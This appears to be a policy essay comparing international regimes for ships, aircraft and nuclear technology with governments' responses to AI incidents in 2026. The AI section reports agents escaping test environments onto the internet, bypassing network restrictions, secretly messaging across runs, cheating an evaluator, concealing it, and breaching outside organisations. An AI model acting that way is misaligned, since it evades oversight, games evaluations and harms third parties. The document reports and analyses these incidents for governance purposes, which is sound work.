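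By November 2026 the agency was asking for much less than the full access the safeguards agreement provides for. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return. Iran replied that even talks about this were impossible in the current security situation, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*. Inspectors could visit only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. For the rest of Iran's declared material, including the 440 kilograms, the agency could no longer rule out diversion to a weapons programme.

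## How long control took and how much disasters had to do with it

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes in 2006, 61 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Governments reached the other stages of control at very different speeds. The table shows how many years each step came after the event with which the history of its field usually begins: the sinking of the Titanic for ships, the first regular international air services for aircraft, and Hiroshima for nuclear technology.

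| Step | Ships, from 1912 | Aircraft, from 1919 | Nuclear technology, from 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed treaty | 1914 − 1912 = 2 | 1919 − 1919 = 0 | 1956 − 1945 = 11 |
| Working body | 1958 − 1912 = 46 | 1947 − 1919 = 28 | 1957 − 1945 = 12 |
| Binding rules | 1980 − 1912 = 68 | 1948 − 1919 = 29 | 1970 − 1945 = 25 |
| Inspection | 2016 − 1912 = 104 | 1999 − 1919 = 80 | 1962 − 1945 = 17 |
| Penalties | 1982 − 1912 = 70 | 2006 − 1919 = 87 | 2006 − 1945 = 61 |

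The working bodies are IMO, ICAO and the IAEA. Binding rules for ships date from tacit acceptance under the 1974 safety convention. For aircraft they date from 14 April 1948, when ICAO's Council adopted its first standards on crew licences, according to ICAO's *Personnel Licensing* (2018). For nuclear technology they date from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspection means mandatory audits of governments in shipping and aviation. For nuclear technology it means the IAEA's first inspection, which took place at a Norwegian research reactor, according to Grumm's *IAEA safeguards*. Penalties date from the year several states began applying them together, through the Paris MoU for ships, the EU's list of banned airlines for aircraft and UN sanctions for nuclear technology.

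Other dates are defensible. The 1929 ship safety convention bound its parties from 1933, which would cut the figure for binding rules from 68 years to 21. ICAN was at work in 1922 and could amend its own rules, so one could count aviation as having a body and binding rules within three years. Using the IAEA's first safeguards rules, from 1961, would give 16 years for nuclear technology instead of 25. But whichever dates one picks, shipping and aviation had treaties for most of a century before anyone audited the governments that had signed them.

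These dates are also only starting points. Grumm, who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, recalls that in 1959 it had five professionals and two secretaries. By 1970 it had 40 inspectors, who made 172 inspections that year. By 1986 it had 190, who made 2,050. IMO's audits are still at an early stage. IMO has 176 members, and the six summaries listed in its *Member State Audit Scheme* cover 82 audits between 2016 and 2022.

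### Counting from a different event

How long control took depends heavily on the event you count from. IMO came into being 46 years after the Titanic sank, 69 years after the Washington conference of 1889 turned down a permanent commission, and ten years after the Geneva conference approved its treaty. Mandatory audits of flag states came 104 years after the Titanic sank but 17 years after the wreck of the Erika. ICAO's audits came 80 years after the first international air services and nine years after the Avianca crash. The IAEA began work 12 years after Hiroshima and four years after Eisenhower's speech.

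Both ways of counting are correct. Counting from the Titanic measures how long passengers travelled without a given kind of control, while counting from the latest wreck or speech gives a rough idea of how long governments need once they want to act. In these cases they needed between four and 17 years. The Paris MoU, which built on an earlier agreement, began operating four years after the Amoco Cadiz ran aground. Most of the 104 years therefore passed while governments did not strongly want the next step.

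### Agreement without a disaster

Governments sometimes act without a disaster to prompt them, but international regimes have "rarely emerged from foresight alone", according to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House. One exception is the Paris Convention of 1919. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, adds the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which governments negotiated before any major disaster in either place.

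The best-known exception is the treaty on the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying the ozone that filters ultraviolet light. The expected harm was mostly skin cancer, spread over decades. Chemical companies fought regulation for ten years. Meanwhile the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) brought governments together, and in March 1985 they adopted a framework convention that committed them to little beyond research and cooperation.

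Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Every country has since joined, and production of ozone-destroying substances has fallen by about 98 per cent since 1990. In 1987 nobody could point to large numbers of victims. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that even the hole played no formal part in the talks, because scientists had not yet proved what caused it.

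The Option Space attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to preparation. UNEP had the forum ready, the Reagan administration came to support a strong treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and switched sides. The solutions were less finished than this suggests. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, and governments added the fund to help poorer countries only in 1990. The protocol could begin with a half-measure because it was easy to strengthen. If consensus fails, two thirds of the parties can vote for deeper cuts in substances it already covers, provided they include majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries. Those cuts bind every party, whereas IMO members can opt out of an amendment by objecting.

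So a disaster is not necessary for international control. Governments probably do need an alarm of some kind, such as the ozone hole or the fear of crashes in 1919, but this tells us little, since they seldom negotiate about a danger that nobody has noticed.

### Chernobyl

Chernobyl best supports the claim that a disaster is enough to bring about international control. Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the power station in Soviet Ukraine were running a test on reactor 4 with several safety systems switched off. The reactor, whose design made it unstable at low power, exploded, and fallout spread over much of Europe. According to The Option Space, the authorities moved about 116,000 people at first and another 210,000 after 1990.

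The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station, detected radiation that had not come from their own plant, and the Soviet government admitted an accident only after Sweden pressed it. No general treaty obliged a government to report such an accident. Farmers and health officials in other countries lost two days in which they could have kept cattle indoors or tested milk.

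Government experts met at the IAEA in Vienna on 21 July and finished drafting two conventions by 15 August. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Under the Convention on Early Notification, a state must immediately report an accident if it may spread significant radiation across a border. The Convention on Assistance sets out how a state can ask for help and how the IAEA passes the request on. Other states must say promptly whether they can help, but they do not have to provide it.

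The Option Space credits this speed to the existence of the IAEA. By comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even though governments deliberately used a fast procedure. The Soviet Union already belonged to the agency and could attend without accepting a forum convened by its rivals, and the agency's staff knew both reactors and treaty law. The alternatives were worse, since the Security Council had the veto, the UN's disaster relief office knew little about reactors, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development did not include the Soviet Union. The IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, which gave the experts something close to a draft to build on.

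The two conventions also required little of governments, which had to share information and answer requests, and nobody had to alter a reactor. The notification convention needed only three states to consent before it took effect, compared with 21 for the shipping organisation's treaty, and it was in force by 27 October. Governments could probably meet and draft so quickly because of the IAEA, but the light obligations help to explain why they agreed.

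Governments took eight more years to agree on how safely a country must build and run its reactors, and the result was much weaker than the scale of the accident might suggest. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 relies on peer review. About every three years, each party writes a report on its own nuclear power stations. The other parties read it, send written questions and discuss the answers in groups in Vienna. These discussions are confidential. The IAEA serves as secretariat but does not judge the reports, and the convention provides for no inspectors to check them. A party that submits a poor report, or none, faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

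Peer review still has some value, because a government has to prepare answers to questions from regulators who run similar reactors and know where the weak points are. But those regulators work mainly from a report that the government under review wrote itself. If the *Marigold*, the ferry with too few lifeboats, sailed under such a system, other governments could question the flag state about the ship's certificate, but no port inspector would check the number of lifeboats.

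Fischer noticed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance while nuclear energy was doing well and gave it more to do when things went badly. Similarly, after the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled its oil off Cornwall in 1967, IMO set up a legal committee to work on liability and a group to deal with pollution. In both fields, disasters expanded the work of a body that governments had already founded for other reasons.

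### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Two other nuclear accidents involved the same agency as Chernobyl but led to no new treaty. On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and a series of operator errors melted part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but around 140,000 people left the area after officials made contradictory statements. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had been released 12 days before the meltdown.

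The accident had large effects inside the United States. A presidential commission led to reforms at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the national regulator, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members inspect one another's plants. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors. Abroad, governments mostly sent observers, asked for the American reports and reviewed their own rules. The IAEA reassessed its safety standards, which stayed voluntary, and from 1982 offered to send expert teams to review power stations at the host government's request.

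Fischer counts Three Mile Island among the accidents that widened the agency's role, while The Option Space stresses that the accident produced no agreement. Both are right, because the agency's new work was advice that governments could decline. The accident exposed faults in American regulation that the United States could fix alone, and it did not show that any international rule was missing. Its longer influence came through the industry. After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which copied the American institute's system of mutual inspection.

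On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, as Chernobyl had. An early Japanese estimate put the radioactive release at about a tenth of Chernobyl's, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*, and most of the material ended up in the Pacific. That September the IAEA's members endorsed a voluntary action plan that encouraged governments to reassess their plants and invite reviews.

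Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required governments to ensure that new plants were designed to prevent an accident from contaminating land for years, and to apply the same aim to existing plants. The clause on existing plants was the more expensive one, because it could have meant rebuilding reactors already in use. The United States and Russia were among the countries opposed. When the parties met in Vienna in February 2015, they could not agree on the amendment and instead adopted a declaration with similar aims but no legal force. Even if they had adopted the amendment, it would have needed ratification by three quarters of the parties and would have bound only those that ratified it. The shipping safety convention had dropped a similar ratification rule in 1974.

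The most obvious difference between Chernobyl and the other two accidents is that its harm crossed borders. The IAEA existed at the time of all three, so its existence does not set Chernobyl apart. But the comparison is complicated by the Chernobyl conventions, which were already in force by 2011 and had closed the most glaring gap. The remaining task was to make reactors safer, and even after Chernobyl governments had been unwilling to accept that from an international body.

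### Policy windows and focusing events

The best-known theory of why an event changes policy at one moment and not another is in John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon, an American political scientist, spent several years interviewing officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy. He found three largely independent processes. Officials learn of problems through statistics, complaints or accidents. Specialists work on proposals for years, often before anyone has a use for them. Politics changes with elections and shifts in the public mood.

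Major change becomes likely when all three come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Someone has to use the window, and he called the people who do so policy entrepreneurs because they invest time and reputation in a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. Windows close quickly, since officials move on or the public decides that the problem has been dealt with. Kingdon thought that an accident usually could not open a window alone, and that it mostly reinforced a worry people already had.

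The theory fits the Titanic well. The danger of ice was familiar and shipping companies had already tried fixed lanes, so when Britain stopped resisting joint rules, the delegates had plenty to draw on. The First World War then closed the policy window before most governments had ratified the rules. The theory also covers Chicago in 1944, where politics opened the window without an accident. In the ozone talks, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, was a clear example of a policy entrepreneur.

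Kingdon studied one national government, however, and a treaty needs favourable politics in several countries at once. The theory is also easy to apply after the fact. Historians can usually find a proposal and an energetic official behind a treaty, and where no treaty followed they can blame unfavourable politics.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, and that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of the event at almost the same time as policymakers, which leaves officials no time to agree on an account in private. Chernobyl met this last condition only because Swedish instruments detected the radiation.

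Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, partly through testimony to Congress, and found that the size of a disaster did not determine its political effect. Earthquakes had an organised community of scientists and engineers who brought proposals to Congress, and hurricanes had much less of one. Oil spills mobilised environmental groups. After about 14 years of argument over who should pay for spills, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. This supports Kingdon's view that a disaster mostly helps people who already have proposals ready. The evidence covers attention and laws in one country, and treaties may work differently.

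### Five conditions

The Option Space used Kingdon's framework to ask when a warning shot leads to an international agreement, with AI in mind. From cases that included Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, it drew five conditions that make agreement more likely:

- a body with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists
- the cause is clear
- the harm crosses borders
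- governments' interests point the same way
- workable solutions are available

The table applies them to six cases. The Option Space does not analyse the Titanic and covers Fukushima in a single sentence, so the rows for those two cases extend its scheme.

| Case | Body | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Politics | Solutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty in 21 months, five ratifications |
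| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Domestic | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Probable | Expected | Yes | Partly | Strong treaty in two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two narrow treaties in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Voluntary plan |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Treaty text in 2025, without the United States |

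COVID-19 is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that a large enough disaster will bring about international control. It killed millions of people across almost every country, and the World Health Organization had existed since 1948. Governments still took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and left the rules on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens for later talks. The fallout from Chernobyl clearly came from one reactor, but governments disputed the origin of the virus, which damaged relations between the United States and China.

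The Titanic case suggests that states can agree a treaty without meeting the first condition, since thirteen of them signed a detailed one without any permanent body. But they had no organisation to preserve the agreement through the war and press governments to ratify it afterwards. This fits the Chatham House paper's finding that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions. Its examples include the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments tightened the rules for banks through a committee that had existed since the 1970s.

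The Option Space notes that the conditions it lists overlap and depend on chance political developments, and calls the result "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model". The conditions overlap because, for example, harm that crosses borders is one reason governments' interests align. Political alignment also comes close to restating the outcome, since governments that agree on a treaty must have had interests that allowed it.

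### The disasters that led to nothing

Histories of IMO, ICAO and the IAEA start from organisations that exist and look back for the event that led to them, so they leave out disasters that led to no new organisation. In July 1898 the French liner La Bourgogne sank after a collision in the Atlantic, killing about 550 people, and no safety treaty followed. In December 1987 the ferry Doña Paz collided with a tanker in the Philippines. More than 4,000 people died by most estimates, over twice as many as on the Titanic. The safety convention did not cover the voyage because it was between two ports in the same country, and governments did not extend the convention to such voyages.

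Some disasters are missing because a government hid them. On 29 September 1957, two days before the IAEA's first General Conference opened, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 10,000 people over the next two years and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. It was among the worst nuclear accidents, but it could not be a focusing event by Birkland's definition.

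Looking back from each safety body to the accident before it can exaggerate how much accidents matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that governments founded 12 safety bodies in a century, nine of them within five years after a serious accident. If three quarters of all five-year periods contained a serious accident anyway, chance alone would produce the same share. And if there were 300 such accidents in the century and nine led to a body, the chance of any one doing so was 3 per cent. Ships sank so often before 1914 that a historian could have found a recent wreck to explain a treaty signed in almost any year.

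The Option Space partly avoided this problem by including cases with little or no agreement. But it chose its cases because they were well documented and often cited in debates about AI, and well-known disasters are more likely to have had consequences. The Chatham House paper studied three crises, all famous.

A fair sample would start from a list of events chosen without regard to what happened afterwards. For accidents, researchers could use EM-DAT, a database at the University of Louvain in Belgium that records disasters since 1900, including industrial and transport accidents. Its entry rules, such as ten or more deaths, do not depend on the political response. But they would miss the ozone hole and most near misses, so a study of warnings would need a separate list of such events. Researchers would then have to compare the years after a disaster with quiet years, to see how many treaties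 governments sign when nothing has gone wrong.

Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a response. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on major industrial accidents nine years later, but most countries have never ratified it. One researcher might record that as a treaty and another as a failure. Researchers would also need to have conditions such as political alignment judged from documents written before the outcome, ideally by people who did not know it.

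Birkland's study comes closest to this design, because it compared whole classes of events and included disasters to which Congress paid little attention. Doing the same for treaties would be harder, because major accidents with cross-border effects are rare in any one technology and each changes the conditions for the next, as Chernobyl did for Fukushima. To get enough cases, researchers would have to combine fields as different as shipping, chemicals and public health, and the differences between those fields might matter more than what the cases had in common.

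## AI incidents of 2026 and the international response

In each of the AI incidents of 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing every step, entered computer systems that their developers had not meant them to reach. Nobody is known to have died, but the incidents alarmed governments because of what more capable systems might do in the same situation. Researchers call such an event a warning shot, meaning one that falls short of a global catastrophe but makes a larger future risk plain to governments and the public.

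### Agents that left their tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models online, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills in a closed environment. The agents escaped onto the internet to cheat on the test, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

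The attack was part of a longer episode that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions, exchanged messages between test runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

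The known harm was the breach itself. OpenAI had poor feedback about what its agents were doing, since it traced the attack to them only after the victim had disclosed it publicly.

Other companies then reported their own incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a configuration error had given the models internet access. Meta reported that its agents had also hacked into outside systems after getting internet access by mistake, and said it was investigating. Anthropic paused some of its training in late July and built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. OpenAI promised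 stricter checks on its models and more isolated test environments.

On 23 September Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. A government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. The government still called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. Sweden made a similar complaint about disclosure after Chernobyl. No treaty like the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident appears to cover AI agents that enter another country's systems.

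Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies responsible. METR presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate, and Australia could review what happened on its own portal but not inside OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, may learn more. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, from the commentary blog AI Central, it is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contain and disclose such incidents, and plans to compel testimony from the companies' executives and from METR. No international body has a right to examine any of these companies.

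### The scientific panel's brief

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN cannot review or change the panel's findings. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning they may not tell governments what to do, and must leave out military uses of AI, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

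On 21 September the panel published its first brief, which covered the Hugging Face attack. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

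The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes this kind of failure from an ordinary mistake. As a system becomes more competent, it usually gives fewer wrong answers out of ignorance, but if it pursues the wrong goal, it may get worse because it becomes better at reaching that goal. The panel thinks current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it says that stopping these agents does not prove people could stop more capable ones.

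Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel presented a company's failure to supervise its tests as a technical mystery, and would rather apply existing corporate liability rules. The panel's findings partly support them. The panel calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson and lists failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response. The two sides disagree more about the remedy, since better containment would have stopped these agents but might not stop ones that can plan around it. Either way, a regulator would have to start by checking how companies contain their tests.

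The panel could not check this itself and relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and existing research. It observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good argument for shared reporting. It described practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but recommended none of them.

### The Security Council

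Two days later France, which held the Security Council presidency, convened the council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The council therefore heard from the heads of both the company whose agents had carried out the attack and the company they had attacked.

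Amodei made the most specific requests. He asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also pledged that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, but said the problem was bigger than any one company. Bengio disputed the industry's claim that competition leaves it no choice. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the council, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

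The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for stronger regulation, emergency mechanisms and cooperation across borders. The meeting was a briefing, and either country could veto any later binding resolution on the subject.

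### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China made a narrower arrangement with each other. Before Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. On 25 September the American government announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

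The channel provides a kind of feedback and involves the two governments whose cooperation matters most. But each government decides which incidents to report, and neither can check what the other leaves out. The channel also would not have helped Australia, which is not part of it.

### Proposals at the General Assembly

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that September, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Britain proposed global principles, Türkiye a UN convention, Germany mandatory testing and incident reporting, and Austria an agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Regroup Playbook.

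The proposal with the most backing was A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. It would require developers to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators the access they need. Governments would share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Biometric Update reported that 22 leaders signed, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and the European Commission, while Regroup Playbook reported that more than 30 countries backed the proposal. The United States and China did not sign.

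Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Governments also began with a framework convention when they acted to protect the ozone layer. Balakrishnan treated technical standards and verification as jobs for separate institutions, and pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, for standards and to the IAEA for verification. He acknowledged that countries do not trust one another, and wanted to begin with comparable testing methods and incident reports across borders. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations on Singapore's proposal.

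The drafters would still have to decide whether one country must recognise another's safety evaluations, as ICAO's members recognise one another's certificates. They would also have to choose between an international body with its own powers and enforcement by national governments. Federico Fusco, a legal scholar at Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, points out that incident reporting is limited because the release of a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone has an incident to report. He proposes that developers notify a regulator confidentially and assess the risks before release, but only where a model has serious hacking ability and people could foreseeably be exposed to it.

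The ITU already has a group working on how to identify AI agents and suspend them. It began in July with the support of 54 governments. Its standards could specify what evidence an agent must leave, but governments would have to make companies follow them.

Russia put forward a different kind of resolution, which opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries, and excludes military uses, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A committee of the General Assembly passed it in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Western states objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology, according to the Russian site CNews. The shipping organisation's commercial aims drew similar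 objections in the 1950s.

### An IAEA for AI

Altman and other OpenAI leaders suggested an international authority modeled on the IAEA in 2023, well before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Altman raised the idea again in 2026. According to Regroup Playbook, the authority could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how widely companies deploy a model.

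These powers go beyond those of the IAEA, which cannot stop a member from running a power station that the agency did not help to build. This authority could stop a company from releasing a model, and in that respect it resembles the 1946 plan.

Regroup Playbook doubts that the nuclear model suits AI, because the IAEA tracks scarce physical materials, whereas software is easy to copy and move. It prefers the ICAO model, under which governments would agree on common safety rules for AI and leave export controls and access to computing power to separate deals. They could also adopt aviation's practice of letting airlines and pilots report mistakes without fear that a court will use the reports against them, while still punishing gross negligence. This would address the reporting problem that Australia complained of, but would help less when a company does not know what its agents are doing.

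### The companies' own authority

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

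The authority would turn the companies' safety promises into testable standards. The companies have not decided whether it would test models itself, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. The comparison with FINRA is generous, because stockbrokers must join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI company could presumably leave the new body or never join.

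One reason for a private body is that the American government's testing centre is weak. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its findings, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. Under it, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it does not include penalties, create a supervising agency or name the auditors, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. AI Central argues that the signatories already do all this and would gain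 if it became law, because smaller competitors would have to pay to catch up. That risk is real, but companies' support for a rule does not by itself make the rule bad. Cruise lines also asked for the drill rule that followed the Costa Concordia shipwreck.

### National measures

National governments moved sooner, and some already had the power to act. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. No international body had the power to give such an order. The European Union and California already impose binding duties on developers of the most capable models. On 10 November Australia announced that it would legislate for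 security controls, independent evaluation, rapid incident reports and "significant penalties", with a new regulator to enforce them. The rules would apply to any frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, much as port inspectors can check any visiting foreign ship. The government has published no draft law or starting date. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has called for an independent AI oversight body set up by law. New American legislation is harder to predict, because Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that narrower measures such as mandatory incident reporting might win that many votes.

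The table sorts the main responses by whether they bind anyone, provide for inspection and carry consequences.

| Response | Binding | Inspection | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel's brief | No | No | No |
| Security Council briefing | No | No | No |
| US–China channel | A political promise | No | No |
| Call for Control | No | Calls for outside evaluation | No |
| Singapore's convention | On states that ratify | Proposed | Undecided |
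| Russia's resolution | No | No | No |
| OpenAI leaders' authority | Proposed | Proposed | Limits on deployment |
| Companies' standards authority | On members at most | Undecided | None announced |
| White House accord | No | By auditors the companies choose | No |
| Australia's planned law | On companies operating there | Planned | Planned |

### The next meetings

The General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build support for the next session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is open to all governments, and the scientific panel's reports are meant to inform it. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet next in New York in May 2027. Britain has said it will put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

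At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He did not want a single model for every country. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he also asked for comparable assessments, common terms, shared lessons from serious incidents and help for countries to test AI locally. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

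## Whether international control of AI would need a disaster

Guterres asked for a framework within a year, although AI had caused no disaster like Chernobyl. Many people who also want a framework doubt that governments will agree to one before such a disaster, because they think governments give up freedom of action only after harm that everyone can see.

### Why some expect a disaster first

Wilkinson and colleagues made a careful version of this case in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face attack. They argue that the governments that matter most have no reason to agree, not that they lack foresight. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from a treaty that restrains them. China could not accept checks that let outsiders see a model's weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) or how a company trained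 it. Many poorer countries mainly want access to the technology and depend on American or Chinese suppliers for it.

Regulators are also short of money and information. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI law. A December 2025 estimate put the largest data-centre operators' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, and the companies now plan to spend more than that. Regulators mostly have to rely on what developers tell them. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes it too damaging to do nothing, though they stress that they do not want one.

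The head of one AI company has apparently reached a similar conclusion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV in February 2026 that this executive, whom he did not name, thought a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" was the best case because it would get governments to regulate. Gilman writes in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, an account of a later interview with Russell, that the executive feared governments would otherwise not intervene until something bigger and irreversible happened.

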